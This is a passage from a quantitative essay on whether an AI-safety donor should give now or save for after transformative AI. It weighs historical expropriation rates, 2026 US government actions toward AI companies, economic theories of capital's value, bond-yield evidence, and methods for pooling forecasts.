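| What the rate measures | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide expropriation, larger stock markets counting for more | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Nationwide expropriation, every country counting equally | 0.07% | 0.7% |
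| Dickens's allowance for all complete expropriation | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-lived foundations failing through expropriation or value drift | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Nations ceasing to exist | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The expropriation rates come from a yearbook of investment returns by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, which covers 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018. Two of the 23, Russia and China, expropriated owners nationwide after communist revolutions. Dickens doubled the 0.05% to allow for governments that single out particular people or institutions, and suspected that the result was too high.

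Two events in about 2,700 country-years are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such events are independent, the data fit any rate from about 0.01% to 0.27% a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because the Chinese revolution was partly modeled on the Russian one. The sample also leaves out Cuba and most of the Eastern European countries where communist governments took over private industry. Dickens argues that this hardly matters, since the 23 countries make up 98% of the world's stock market value. That is a fair point about where investors have their money today, but a less convincing reason to ignore those cases when estimating how often governments seize property, because abolishing a stock market reduces a country's share of that value.

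The data are too thin to support Dickens's further conclusion that the rate in developed countries is probably below 0.05%. Dickens draws it because none of these countries appears among the expropriations. When something hasn't happened in n years of observation, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible yearly rate at 3/n. Even if all 21 other countries had been developed throughout the 118 years, the limit would be 0.12%. Many of them were poor for much of the period, so the limit for developed countries is higher.

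The 0.5% figure for foundations has a weaker basis. Trammell called it very tentative, and based it on what he described as a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last. It combines confiscation with foundations abandoning their founders' purposes, and only confiscation is a state takeover.

The 0.5% figure for nations is the rate at which they cease to exist, not the rate of state takeover. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist in 1993 and its citizens kept their savings, while Cuba's government expropriated private owners and Cuba still exists. The figure is useful for judging how long regimes last, but if Ruth used it for confiscation, her estimate would be five times Dickens's allowance for no good reason.

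None of these figures measures how often governments take over companies. Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947 and its railways in 1948, and compensated the owners, but it still counts as having had no nationwide expropriations. The low rates are therefore no reassurance to a donor who mainly fears that officials will take over the leading AI laboratories.

A reader of the essay also questioned Dickens's decision to ignore partial seizures, such as the US government's forced purchase of citizens' gold at below-market rates, arguing that two chances of losing half one's assets should be about as bad as one chance of losing everything. Dickens answered that in the standard model each lost dollar does more harm than the one before, and losing everything is infinitely bad. That model suits a sole funder. Ruth has a tiny part of a large pool, so her last dollar does about as much good as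 her first, and the reader is right in her case. Partial seizures belong in her rate of return. A 3% yearly chance of losing half the fund would lower her 7% growth to about 5.4%.

### Whether those rates apply to an AI transition

To use these figures for her state takeover share, Ruth has to turn a yearly rate into a probability for the whole transition. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year transition has a 1% chance of bringing complete expropriation. The transition would have to last about fifty years for confiscation alone to account for the 5% in her earlier example.

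The 1% estimate is probably too low, because it treats the arrival of transformative AI as ten ordinary years. Russia and China expropriated owners during revolutions, so the number of confiscations per upheaval may be the more relevant rate. If the 23 countries went through twenty wars, occupations and revolutions on that scale in the twentieth century (an invented number), two confiscations would give a rate of 10%. With forty upheavals, the rate would be 5%. Historians could disagree about which events to include, and each choice would change the estimate more than any refinement of the yearly rate.

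The historical data could overstate or understate the risk of confiscation. Russia and China were poor and unstable when their revolutions came, while the leading AI companies are in a rich country with strong courts, where the government could get most of what it wanted through taxes. On the other hand, governments that seize property today scare away investors and skilled people they need. If AI systems did most of the work, a government might need neither and would lose much less by seizing property. The data can't show how governments would act without this restraint, because it was present throughout the period covered.

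Donors can protect themselves from confiscation better than from extinction. Ruth could hold assets in several countries, and Dickens suggests that foreign real estate is probably the safest legal option. He also cites the investment writer William Bernstein, who concluded that such protection probably isn't worth the cost for individuals. That seems right if the risk of confiscation is 0.1% a year. But if the arrival of transformative AI carries a 10% risk and is perhaps a few years away, a large foundation might want to redo the calculation.

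### US government action in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from news reports, and nearly all of it concerns control of AI companies. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued separate designations under two laws, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

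That ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Just Security, the order calls for a "voluntary framework" for sharing and reviewing the most capable models and expressly creates no mandatory license. Just Security argues that any attempt to require a license without support in existing law would quickly fail in court.

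On June 12, the government used another tool, export controls, to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, wherever they were. Because this included some of Anthropic's own employees, the company said it had to disable both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

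Eighteen days is very short for a lawsuit. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court took almost two months to stop him, which lawyers remember as fast. Courts might well prevent a permanent nationalization, but they may be too slow to prevent a three-week intervention. If the critical period of AI development is also short, a temporary intervention could settle who controls the technology.

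Two explanations of these events have different implications for Ruth. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes them as the start of compulsory licensing, and notes that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes them the same way, and reports that the administration finalized its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. If this explanation is right, officials are responding to what the models can do and will probably intervene more as AI improves. That would make a state takeover more likely around the time transformative AI arrives, and raise Ruth's share.

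In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critic suspects instead that officials were continuing a feud with Anthropic and that the model hadn't really frightened them. If so, the risk depends on who is president and which companies have annoyed them, and it might disappear after an election regardless of what AI can do by then. The treatment of GPT-5.6 favors fear as the explanation, since OpenAI wasn't part of the feud, while the San Francisco ruling favors the feud. Both explanations could easily be true. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules, which makes it hard to predict under either explanation.

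None of this was nationalization, since Anthropic kept its shareholders, its managers and the restrictions the Pentagon objected to. The government showed that it could stop a company from selling a product and punish it for setting conditions, but not that it could tell the company what to build. Metaculus forecasters don't seem to have seen these events as a step toward a government-run project, since their forecasts of one were almost the same in October 2026 as in late 2024.

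The interventions still matter to a safety donor. The appeals court accepted that a company's safety restrictions could endanger military operations. If Ruth funds research that leads a company to adopt such restrictions, the company may now lose government business as a result. A researcher who depended on Fable 5 to test other AI systems would have had to stop work for 18 days, even with a grant.

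Government ownership of AI companies has also become a serious topic. In June, Trump described a public partnership in AI companies as "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of these companies, although no legal mechanism for this exists (Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In late September, Trump told an interviewer that he would not nationalize the leading laboratories. When asked about taking shares, as the government had done with the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says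 the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A 5% stake would give the government little control, and would cost existing owners about 5% of their holdings if the government paid nothing for it. Taking a 50% stake without payment would confiscate part of the wealth meant for charity, even if the law never mentioned charities. The state would take up to half of the perhaps $400 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors. Ruth's own fund would lose very little if she held shares in thousands of companies, and her $10 million would become a larger share of the money left for AI safety.

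## Economic models and asset prices on what money will buy

Even if no government ever touches Ruth's $10 million, it could lose its influence after transformative AI arrives. People who predict that money won't matter can mean any of four things:

- The currency or property system ends. A single AI might plan the whole economy without prices, or AI systems might stop honoring human claims to shares and land. (Confiscation by a government counts as state takeover.)
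- Abundance makes what money buys trivial. Ruth could pay for a million vaccinations, but everyone already has them.
- The donor's portion of total wealth shrinks. Ruth keeps her $10 million, while others have so much that they outbid her for anything scarce.
- The things that matter are no longer for sale. Machines or a closed circle of officials make the important decisions, and no grant can reach them.

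| What happens | Can Ruth still buy goods? | Can she still influence contested decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Property ends | No | No |
| Abundance | Yes, but few people need them | Possibly |
| Her portion shrinks | Yes | Less and less |
| Decisions are not for sale | Yes | No |

In the last two cases, a fund that buys malaria treatments could go on working for decades, unlike one that tries to influence AI policy.

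### The case that money will matter less

The best-known warning comes from OpenAI. According to heise's *Investments are donations*, the company told investors on its website that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation. The reason it gave was that nobody knows what role money will play once AGI exists, rather than that the business might fail. This is weak evidence because OpenAI admitted uncertainty without predicting anything, a company loses little by lowering its investors' expectations, and OpenAI wanted a more profit-oriented structure at the time that could attract more investors.

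Economic theory offers a better argument, based on abundance. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagines a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Each can get richer by digging another oasis. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total than before. The same could happen to owners of AI if some important goods still needed human workers. Machine-made goods would become cheap, people would spend more of their income on whatever stayed scarce, and capital's share of income could fall.

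Some goods may stay scarce because buyers want a human to make them. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* imagines communities forming around creators' work, but concedes that this might be wishful thinking.

Abundance is mostly good news for a donor, and it would have to be nearly complete to make a fund pointless. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected many deaths from malaria and other infectious diseases in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. Resources will also be finite however rich the world becomes, and many separate owners will need prices as long as they trade with each other, although a single planner could do without them.

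### The case that capital will matter more

It is surprisingly hard to buy talent today. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX, had more money for most of its history and employs almost as many people, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Rich employers often can't tell who is brilliant, and those who are may not want the job. Charities have the same problem. AI workers would mostly solve it, because a developer can copy the best one for every customer for less than a human salary. Donors could then buy results that no amount of money can buy now, which is also why MacAskill wants to save for that period.

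The same change would take power away from people who work for a living. States educate and protect their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and strikes work because employers need the strikers' labor. If machines did all the work, people without capital would have little to bargain with, and those who were rich at the start could keep their advantage permanently. Big reductions in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues. A donor who accepts this should expect a saved dollar to do more good in the residual, which favors saving, but should also raise the lock-in share, which weighs against it.

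Trammell explains why capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise. If robots can build and operate other robots, this limit disappears and capital's share approaches 100%. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

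In practice some people save more and invest better, and Trammell expects them to end up with nearly all wealth. Ruth doesn't fit that description well, so her capital could easily lose power even as capital in general gains it. If she pays out 5% of her fund every year while other investors reinvest everything at the same return, her share of total wealth falls by 87% over forty years. Her return may also be lower, because new AI firms often stay private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

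In *Dos Capital*, Zvi objects that this forecast depends on several unstated premises. If they fail, the results fall under different outcomes on Ruth's list. If the world stops supporting human life, that is catastrophe. If humans no longer hold most of the capital, or can't manage it sensibly when machines outthink them, the result is either catastrophe or a shrinking portion. If nobody respects property claims on the scale of galaxies, property has ended. These are good objections to a forecast about the very long run, but Ruth needs property to last only for the few decades in which she plans to spend, and it is much more likely to last that long.

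*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) warns about the shorter run by comparing humans who own an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned almost all the capital, ran politics and lived on rents, yet industrialization ended their dominance. The comparison fits a shrinking share of wealth better than an end of property, since a family could keep its estate for generations while factories made other people richer. Such a decline should worry a donor less than an aristocrat, because rents from a declining estate can still pay for medicine.

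In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AIs might leave human property alone even if they had no use for human labor, because taking it could damage the capital markets they relied on. This would protect people strongly if humans and AIs held the same shares under the same rules. But governments have often seized one group's property while the rest of the market carried on, and AIs could presumably tell human owners from AI owners just as easily.

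### Ten times the money, the same influence

Suppose Ruth wants to support one side in a political fight over an AI law. Other people will spend $190 million on the fight, and each donor's influence equals their part of all the money spent. She could instead buy bed nets, which cost $5 each now and later. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Today | Everyone's money grows tenfold | Ruth's doubles, the rest grows tenfold |
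|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's fund | $10 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Everyone else's money | $190 million | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Bed nets she could buy | 2 million | 20 million | 4 million |
| Her part of the political spending | 5% | 5% | 1% |

In the middle column, Ruth can protect ten times as many people from malaria but has gained no influence over the law. In the last column, her fund has grown at its usual 7% a year for ten years while her rivals have invested in AI. She can buy twice as many nets, but her political influence has fallen by about 15% a year. The huge returns MacAskill expects would help in a contest like this only if her opponents didn't earn them too.

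For a political fund, all the earlier calculations should use that 15% yearly decline instead of 7% growth. Like any partial loss, the decline belongs in the rate of return. It counts as monetary transformation only if her share becomes too small to achieve anything.

The auction example fits advertising and lobbying, where each side's spending mainly cancels out the other's. But political influence doesn't always work this way. Paying for a careful test of an AI system, when nobody else wants to, might change a law for very little money.

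*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a whole economy that competes in this way. In the model, a household's wealth when the AI is invented determines how much AI labor it will control. Households that expect this accept a lower productive return on capital because of its strategic value. If each household's AI labor is proportional to its wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the AI exists, compared with about 3% without the competition.

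### What interest rates can reveal

Nobody who expects money to be useless in 2040 has much reason to lend it until then, so bond prices might contain evidence about abundance and the end of property. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from people's wish to spread their consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer save less, and so do people who expect to be dead. When savings are scarce, borrowers have to pay more for them. Both expectations therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In its simplest form, the relationship is

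r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how fast an additional dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

If γ is 2 and the real rate rises by six percentage points, lenders might expect growth to be three points faster, or a 6% yearly chance of extinction, or half of each. The rate reflects only the sum of the two effects, so Ruth can't use it to divide probability between catastrophe and any of the better outcomes. Stock prices don't solve the problem, because a higher risk of extinction lowers them and faster growth can move them either way.

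To test the link with growth, Chow and his coauthors compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each country's later growth. Higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. But the US series starts in 1999 and the data end in 2022, which leaves about four twenty-year periods that overlap almost completely. They found similar results in a larger sample, which used professional forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries over thirty years. No country in either dataset came near the 30% annual growth that the paper uses to define the good version of transformative AI, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

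In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings more of what people already own, an extra dollar will be worth less later. If it brings treatments that add twenty healthy years to a life, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

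The extinction half of the argument has a practical weakness. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction and borrows heavily to enjoy the time left still has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. Few people seem to borrow this way, so interest rates may understate how much extinction risk lenders see.

### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates are no longer low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% on August 20, which *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) calls a generational rarity. Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75% in a March interview (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He considered that high but within historical norms, and far below where it would be if markets expected 30% growth within a few decades.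 He also said that rates couldn't reveal much about a milder boom with 5% growth. The rise since March is too small to change either judgment.

AI may be raising rates simply because its builders need to borrow. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) attributes rising yields in major economies to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Halperin mentions a single Meta bond of about $27 billion. Heavy borrowing shows that companies expect data centers to be profitable, but it doesn't show that lenders expect utopia or extinction.

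In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) instead blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields, because a fall in AI stocks in early November had almost no effect on them. Yet MarketWatch (2026) reports in *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* that yields had fallen sharply during October's AI sell-off, when frightened investors bought government bonds. Neither episode shows why yields had risen, because frightened investors buy government bonds whatever the reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on interest rates.

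Ruth can still use the yield as a rough check on her own numbers. Her shares for catastrophe and monetary transformation add up to 25% of arrivals, or a 16% chance within ten years. If a bond would be worthless in all those futures, lenders who agreed with her would want an extra 1.7 percentage points of yield a year, more than half of the 2.91%. If they also thought AI was certain to arrive within the decade, they would want 2.9 points, which would leave none of the yield to account for growth or impatience.

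So lenders probably consider these outcomes less likely than Ruth does, or further away. This is only weak evidence against her view. Uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which lowers interest rates and could hide some of the risk. Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and there is no obvious reason to expect bond traders to have done better.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if AI progress had raised lenders' expectations of either growth or extinction. The declines were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI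 sooner. Within 15 trading days of a release, a fall this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.04 after correcting for testing many bonds). Within 30 days, the evidence is weaker (p = 0.13).

On the standard model, the average AI model release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome can be extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, because an additional dollar is worth nothing to its owner in both. The second figure is the closest thing to a market estimate of the chance that money loses its use, but it measures the change in that chance rather than its level, and it can't separate extinction from unlimited plenty.

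Other explanations don't involve the usefulness of money. AI's profits might go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe bonds, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren, who built on an early version of the study, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A simple story about faster AI progress would have to explain both results.

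### Choosing a share without a forecast

No survey or prediction platform seems to have included a question on how likely saved wealth is to lose its influence after transformative AI. Interest rates can't provide an estimate, because a bond pays in full even if its owner can no longer influence anything that matters. Ruth has to set this share by judgment, but she can at least split the judgment into parts that other people can criticize.

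She should start with the arrivals in which none of the other four outcomes comes first, which on her shares are 45% of the total. Many of the stories about money losing its power have already dropped out by then, because they count as lock-in or success. For the remaining futures, she can write down a low and a high chance that each mechanism ends her influence:

| What ends her influence | Low | High |
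|---|---|---|
| Property ends | 2% | 10% |
| Abundance | 3% | 10% |
| Her portion shrinks to almost nothing | 1% | 5% |
| Decisions are not for sale | 4% | 15% |
| Total | 10% | 40% |

These numbers are guesses, and a reader of Beren or Zvi could defend higher ones. Multiplying them by 45% gives monetary transformation a share between 4.5% and 18%. If Ruth's other shares stay the same, a dollar saved for ten years has an expected value of $1.23 at the low end and $1.06 at the high end. She therefore has a case for saving across this range if she wants to buy goods such as bed nets. If she wants to win political fights against investors whose money grows much faster than hers, she should give now in either case.

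## Combining the evidence into shares with ranges

Ruth can now replace her invented shares with estimates supported by some evidence, though there isn't much for about half the outcomes. The table is an illustration, and another reader of the same evidence could defend different numbers in every row. Only the central column adds up to 100%.

| Outcome | Central | Low | High | Main evidence | Where the range comes from |
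|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 15% | 3% | 35% | Surveys, tournaments, platforms | Data: disagreement between groups |
| Lock-in | 15% | 3% | 30% | Theory, loose platform proxies | Judgment |
| Success | 15% | 5% | 35% | Loose survey and platform proxies | Judgment |
| State takeover | 10% | 2% | 20% | Platform forecasts, past seizures | Partly data |
| Monetary transformation | 10% | 5% | 18% | Economic theory | Judgment |
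| Residual | 35% | 10% | 60% | Platform and expert panel forecasts | Judgment |

The low value for catastrophe is 3%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. The high value is close to the average answer at the Summit on Existential Security. Metaculus forecasters put AI-Dystopia at 28% of the futures in which AI matters. If half of those regimes are permanent, the share for lock-in is 14%.

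The success row is the least certain. Singularia stood at 23% on the same basis, but some of those futures belong under other outcomes. In *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), 44 forecasters put the chance at 11%. This is a much stricter proxy, since AI could be safe enough to end the need for donations without being good at philosophy, so the chance of success could be higher than 11%.

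The state takeover row starts from the 11% forecast that a government project will build the first AGI. State takeover is hard to separate from lock-in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could in effect become a world government, because its governing board would decide what the AGI obeys. Ruth would count this as a state takeover if a government ran the project and as a lock-in if a company did. Moving a few points between the two rows doesn't change the residual, so it hardly affects her decision to save.

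The table excludes one large survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion, and most such futures would leave donors with more to do. The 18 risks also overlap, since their probabilities add up to more than 180%.

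### Pooling forecasters who disagree

The 15% for catastrophe combines three groups whose answers differ more than tenfold: 3% for superforecasters, 16.2% for AI researchers and 34% for the summit's specialists. They answered different questions, so any combination is crude. There are two standard ways to do it, both of which *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) defines for any number of outcomes. If forecaster i gives outcome k the probability pᵢₖ and has weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to one, then

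linear pool: pₖ = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢₖ

logarithmic pool: pₖ = C · Πᵢ pᵢₖ^wᵢ

where C rescales the results so that they add up to one. The linear pool is an ordinary average of probabilities. With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the three groups' estimates give 17.7% under the linear pool and 12.7% under the logarithmic one, and the table's 15% lies between them.

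Forecasters disagree about whether to average experts' probabilities or their log odds. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Averaging the log odds yields 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities yields 5.5%. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should say 5.5%. However, averaging log odds has the better record in practice. It was more accurate in a test with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, though that result may not carry over to a transition that happens once.

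Ruth has two reasons to prefer the ordinary average. First, a single answer of 0% makes a logarithmic pool zero, however high the other forecasts are, and seven participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero on extinction. Second, the expected value of a saved dollar rises in proportion to the residual share, so its value under the averaged shares equals the average of its values under each forecaster's shares. The logarithmic pool lacks this property.

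The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters less when forecasters are closer together. In the latest complete readings of the five-worlds questions on Metaculus and Manifold, the probability of extinction is 16.5%, 30% and 7%. The linear pool of the three is 17.8%, and the logarithmic pool, applied to all five worlds at once, is 16.1%. Averaging the odds for each world separately would be a mistake because the resulting probabilities might not add up to 100%.

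Medians have the same problem. They work well for single questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But the five medians of researchers' answers in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* add up to well under 100%, and rescaling them puts extremely bad outcomes at 6.7%, compared with a mean of 9%.

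How much weight should each group get? Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the research organization RAND. They found no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers, who know the technology, against superforecasters, who know how to forecast. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised.)

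Counting every person equally would give the researchers nearly all the weight because so many of them answered. It is better to start with equal weights for the groups and then vary them. If superforecasters get half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each, the linear pool gives 14%. If the specialists get half instead, it gives 22%. The self-selected Harvard audience, with its median of 50%, is a poor candidate for a fourth group.

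Averaging does not remove errors that the groups share. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks and respond to similar incentives, so their mistakes may be correlated. The true uncertainty could easily be wider than the table's range of 3% to 35%.

### Keeping the sum at 100%

The table's low values add up to 28% and its high values to 198%, so neither column is a possible set of shares. If Ruth raises one share, she has to decide which others to lower.

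Suppose she raises catastrophe from 15% to 35%. If she shrinks all the other shares in proportion, the residual falls from 35% to 27% (35% × 65/85). But if she made the change because AI looks harder to control, she should probably take the 20 points from success and lock-in, which both need obedient AI, and the residual stays at 35%. If she made it because she no longer expects a long, messy period after arrival, she might take all 20 points from the residual, leaving 15%. The prospects for her savings therefore depend on which shares she cuts as well as on how much she raises catastrophe.

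A Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to spread uncertainty over shares with a fixed total. Its density is proportional to

Πₖ pₖ^(c·mₖ − 1)

where mₖ is the central share of outcome k and c expresses how much confidence Ruth has in the central shares. With c = 20, the values of c·mₖ are 3 for catastrophe, lock-in and success, 2 for state takeover and monetary transformation, and 7 for the residual. A spreadsheet can draw a random number from a gamma distribution with each of these six values as its shape, then divide each number by their total. Every draw adds up to 100%.

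In 90% of draws, catastrophe falls between 4% and 30%, state takeover between 2% and 23%, and the residual between 19% and 53%. These ranges are similar to those in the table, though the range for the residual is narrower.

The method uses the same c for every outcome, although Ruth has far better evidence on catastrophe than on lock-in. It also makes any two shares negatively correlated, whereas evidence that AI makes power easier to seize should raise the shares of both lock-in and state takeover. She can fix much of this by working in stages. She might first divide the total between seizures of power by humans and everything else, then split each part, using a separate c for each split.

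### When saving beats giving

Let a dollar given today do one unit of good. If Ruth keeps it until after arrival, it grows to R dollars, each of which does e units of good in the residual and none in any other outcome. With a residual share of ρ, the saved dollar does ρ·R·e units on average. Saving wins when this exceeds one:

ρ > 1/(R·e)

The table shows the residual share she would need.

| Growth R | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
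|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | Saving never wins |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | Saving never wins |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 7% | 33% |

Ruth's ordinary 7% a year gives an R of about 2 over ten years. If later money is half as effective, she shouldn't save for the period after arrival, whatever her shares are. Her earlier calculations favored saving because they assumed later money would be just as effective, and also counted the futures in which AI hadn't arrived and she could still give as she does now.

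With e = 0.5, if Ruth's money grows threefold (R = 3), she should save only if the residual is above 67%. Her low, central and high values are 10%, 35% and 60%, so she should give now at all three. If her money grows tenfold (R = 10), the threshold falls to 20%, and she should save at 35% or 60% but still give now at 10%. For saving to be the better choice at her central value, her money has to grow at least 5.7-fold, which takes 26 years at 7% a year and just under ten years at 20%.

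For a donor with broad interests, money might also keep some of its use under success, or under a state takeover that left private accounts alone. Suppose a saved dollar does half as much good in these two outcomes as in the residual. The rule stays the same, except that half of each of their shares counts toward ρ. (When the residual changes in this table, the other five shares change in proportion.)

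| Residual share | With partial value added | R = 3, needs 67% | R = 10, needs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | Give | Save, but only because of partial value |
| 35% | 48% | Give | Save |
| 60% | 68% | Roughly even | Save |

Partial value changes the answer only in two corners of the table. In the low case with R = 10, the answer depends on how broad the fund's purpose is. A fund restricted to AI safety gets nothing from success, so its total is 17%, below the threshold.

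### Which uncertainties change the decision

The residual in Ruth's table varies by a factor of six, but R and e are much less certain. Forethought's podcast mentions returns of 10 to 100 times. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on AI safety philanthropy, estimates that the average AI investment will grow 15-fold as a fraction of the world's wealth. It suggests 400-fold for someone who invests very aggressively and skillfully, though its writer calls that figure unstable. A commenter points out that borrowing to reach such returns risks losing everything if the world turns out even slightly different from what was expected.

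With e = 0.5, a 400-fold gain would justify saving at a residual of 0.5%. But a donor can't assume a large R and hold e fixed, because other donors own AI shares too. In Manifund's example of crowding by other donors, R·e is only 0.02, so no residual could justify saving. Even if the value of an extra dollar falls only with the cube root of total funding, R·e is 1.26, and saving is better only if the residual exceeds 79%, well above the high value in Ruth's table.

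So a better estimate of how fast the value of money falls as funding grows would help her more than a better estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A better estimate of R would too, provided it describes returns in the futures where the residual happens and excludes high returns just before everyone dies.

The width of Ruth's ranges also doesn't affect her choice if she has to decide today, because the rule uses only the average residual share. An average of 35% leads to the same choice whether her range is 30–40% or 10–60%. With c = 20, the residual exceeds 20% in 93% of draws, but she doesn't need that much certainty to save at R = 10. A wide range becomes useful if she can learn more before committing the money, since she could then give in the futures where the residual turns out to be small.

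Giving now can change the shares. The same post estimates that another $1 billion for safety nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. On the central shares, about 41% of the futures in which a takeover is prevented would go to the residual, raising it by 0.06 points. If donors together held $100 billion in savings, with R = 10 and e = 0.5, this increase would let those savings do as much additional good as about $310 million given today, adding nearly a third to the direct effect of the $1 billion.

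A donor who values survival for everything it makes possible has already included what later donations would achieve, and risks counting it twice by adding it separately. This problem doesn't arise for a donor who values today's grants only by the lives they save directly, because that value excludes later donations.

### Small and large donors

The post also shows why a donor can expect enormous returns and still give now. It measures value in millionths of the benefit of preventing an AI takeover. A million dollars given to safety nonprofits today buys about 1.5 of these units. The same million saved to spend on computing power during the intelligence explosion buys about 0.4, or perhaps 1 with better investing. Saved until after the explosion, it buys 0.5, even if its share of world wealth has grown 150-fold. These estimates already include the chance that the money turns out to be useless,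 so Ruth would count that chance twice if she multiplied them by her residual share.

On those numbers, donors should give the next million now. But the writer would spend most of the field's money during the explosion, because safety nonprofits can't absorb it all. Funding them until superintelligence would take about $7 billion in today's money, and more than $100 billion may be available. A donor with $50 billion would soon use up the grants worth 1.5 and reach some worth less than 0.4, at which point saving is better. That donor's e in the rule rises because the alternative has become worse.

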